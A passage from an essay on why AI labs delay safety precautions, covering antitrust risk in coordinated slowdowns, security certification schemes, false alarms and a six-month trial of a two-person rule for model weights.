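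It was also legally risky. Eight days later, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers.

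Most ways to reduce the embarrassment of adopting a precaution first involve showing that others support it. When those others are competitors, their visible support can be used as evidence of an illegal agreement. American antitrust law generally allows a company to copy a rival on its own initiative, but not to agree with that rival to hold back.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

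Antitrust specialists have been less scornful but still mostly opposed. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them about safety agreements between AI companies. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. For instance, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought courts might be unable to weigh safety against harm to competition because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. That panellist preferred guidance to an exemption partly because guidance is easier to withdraw.

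A shared standard for guarding weights should be much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to release models more slowly, since customers would still get the same products at the same time. Labs therefore have a weaker antitrust excuse for not adopting the two-person rule than for not coordinating a slowdown. Waiting for the government's permission can also look bad. After Amodei's essay, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, and said that otherwise he would know they were seeking "regulatory capture".

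### Laws and certificates

A law that binds every competitor avoids the problem of an illegal agreement. The state AI laws do this only in part, because they mostly let developers choose what to promise. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways for the United States to improve security at AI labs:

| Approach | Likely security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
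| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the approaches could help test whether embarrassment causes delay. A certificate would make strict security respectable without forcing any rival to adopt it, so it would reduce r·q much more than c. If labs hurried to earn one, that would suggest embarrassment is an important cause of delay. Competition or expense would seem more important if labs ignored the certificate and tightened security only when a law required it of everyone.

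Even a national law removes only part of c. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. This limit matters for a long pause but hardly affects rules on file access.

### Why some embarrassment is useful

Reducing r·q to zero for every proposal would be a mistake. Grace pointed out that some people get scared more easily than others, and that embarrassment may hold back people who would otherwise act too soon. She advised people who feel embarrassed to check whether they are doing something embarrassing.

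This restraint would do no good if everyone judged their own ideas correctly. With k at 4, an engineer whose idea was worth 2 would keep it to herself anyway. If she mistakenly thought it was worth 9, she would propose it unless she expected to lose 6 in reputation. The same expected loss would stop a colleague whose idea really was worth 9. Embarrassment screens out bad precautions only to the extent that peers think less of them than of good ones, and it works poorly when people misjudge what their peers think.

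Making warnings easier to raise can also overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose a security team can investigate ten warnings a year and receives ten, one of which is right, so it finds the real danger. If warnings become so easy to raise that the team receives fifty, two of them right, it will find only 0.4 real dangers a year on average by picking ten at random. Making warnings easier to raise is an improvement only if the team can check more of them or tell which are worth checking.

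False alarms reduce trust in later alarms, so if a lab announces an emergency every month, people may ignore a serious one. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was hardly worried about fire. Critics who doubted OpenAI's later warnings likewise cited its caution over GPT-2 in 2019.

A lab would do better to require a written estimate of what a new precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent than to ridicule the person proposing it. This requirement would deter careless proposals without deterring people merely because they sound worried.

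### Trying a precaution for a fixed time

A precaution is also easier to support if people know how it will end. The 1974 halt on some genetic experiments had a planned end, and the proposed work stoppage would have one too. An expiry date reduces k, because people give up less time. It may also reduce r, since supporting a six-month trial suggests less worry than supporting a permanent rule.

Suppose the engineer's lab tries the two-person rule for six months at a cost of $10 million. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, as one colleague estimates, the trial prevents $50 million in expected harm. If it is 0.05%, as the other estimates, the trial prevents $2.5 million, so the lab wastes $7.5 million. The sceptic might accept that loss more readily than the $15 million a year that a permanent rule would waste.

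Before starting, the lab should write down which results would end the rule and which would extend it. It could record how long each request takes and hire testers to try to steal a dummy file, with and without the rule. If the testers succeeded equally often either way, the lab would end the rule. If the rule stopped most attempts and requests took no longer than expected, the lab would extend it. Six months without a real theft should carry almost no weight in the decision, because the period is too short.

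Such a trial can settle how much of a burden the rule is and whether it stops a thief, but not how likely an attempted theft is. The two colleagues could accept every result and still disagree about renewing the rule. The lab therefore has to choose in advance who will decide, and it should not choose the manager of the next model release, who would gain most from letting the rule lapse.
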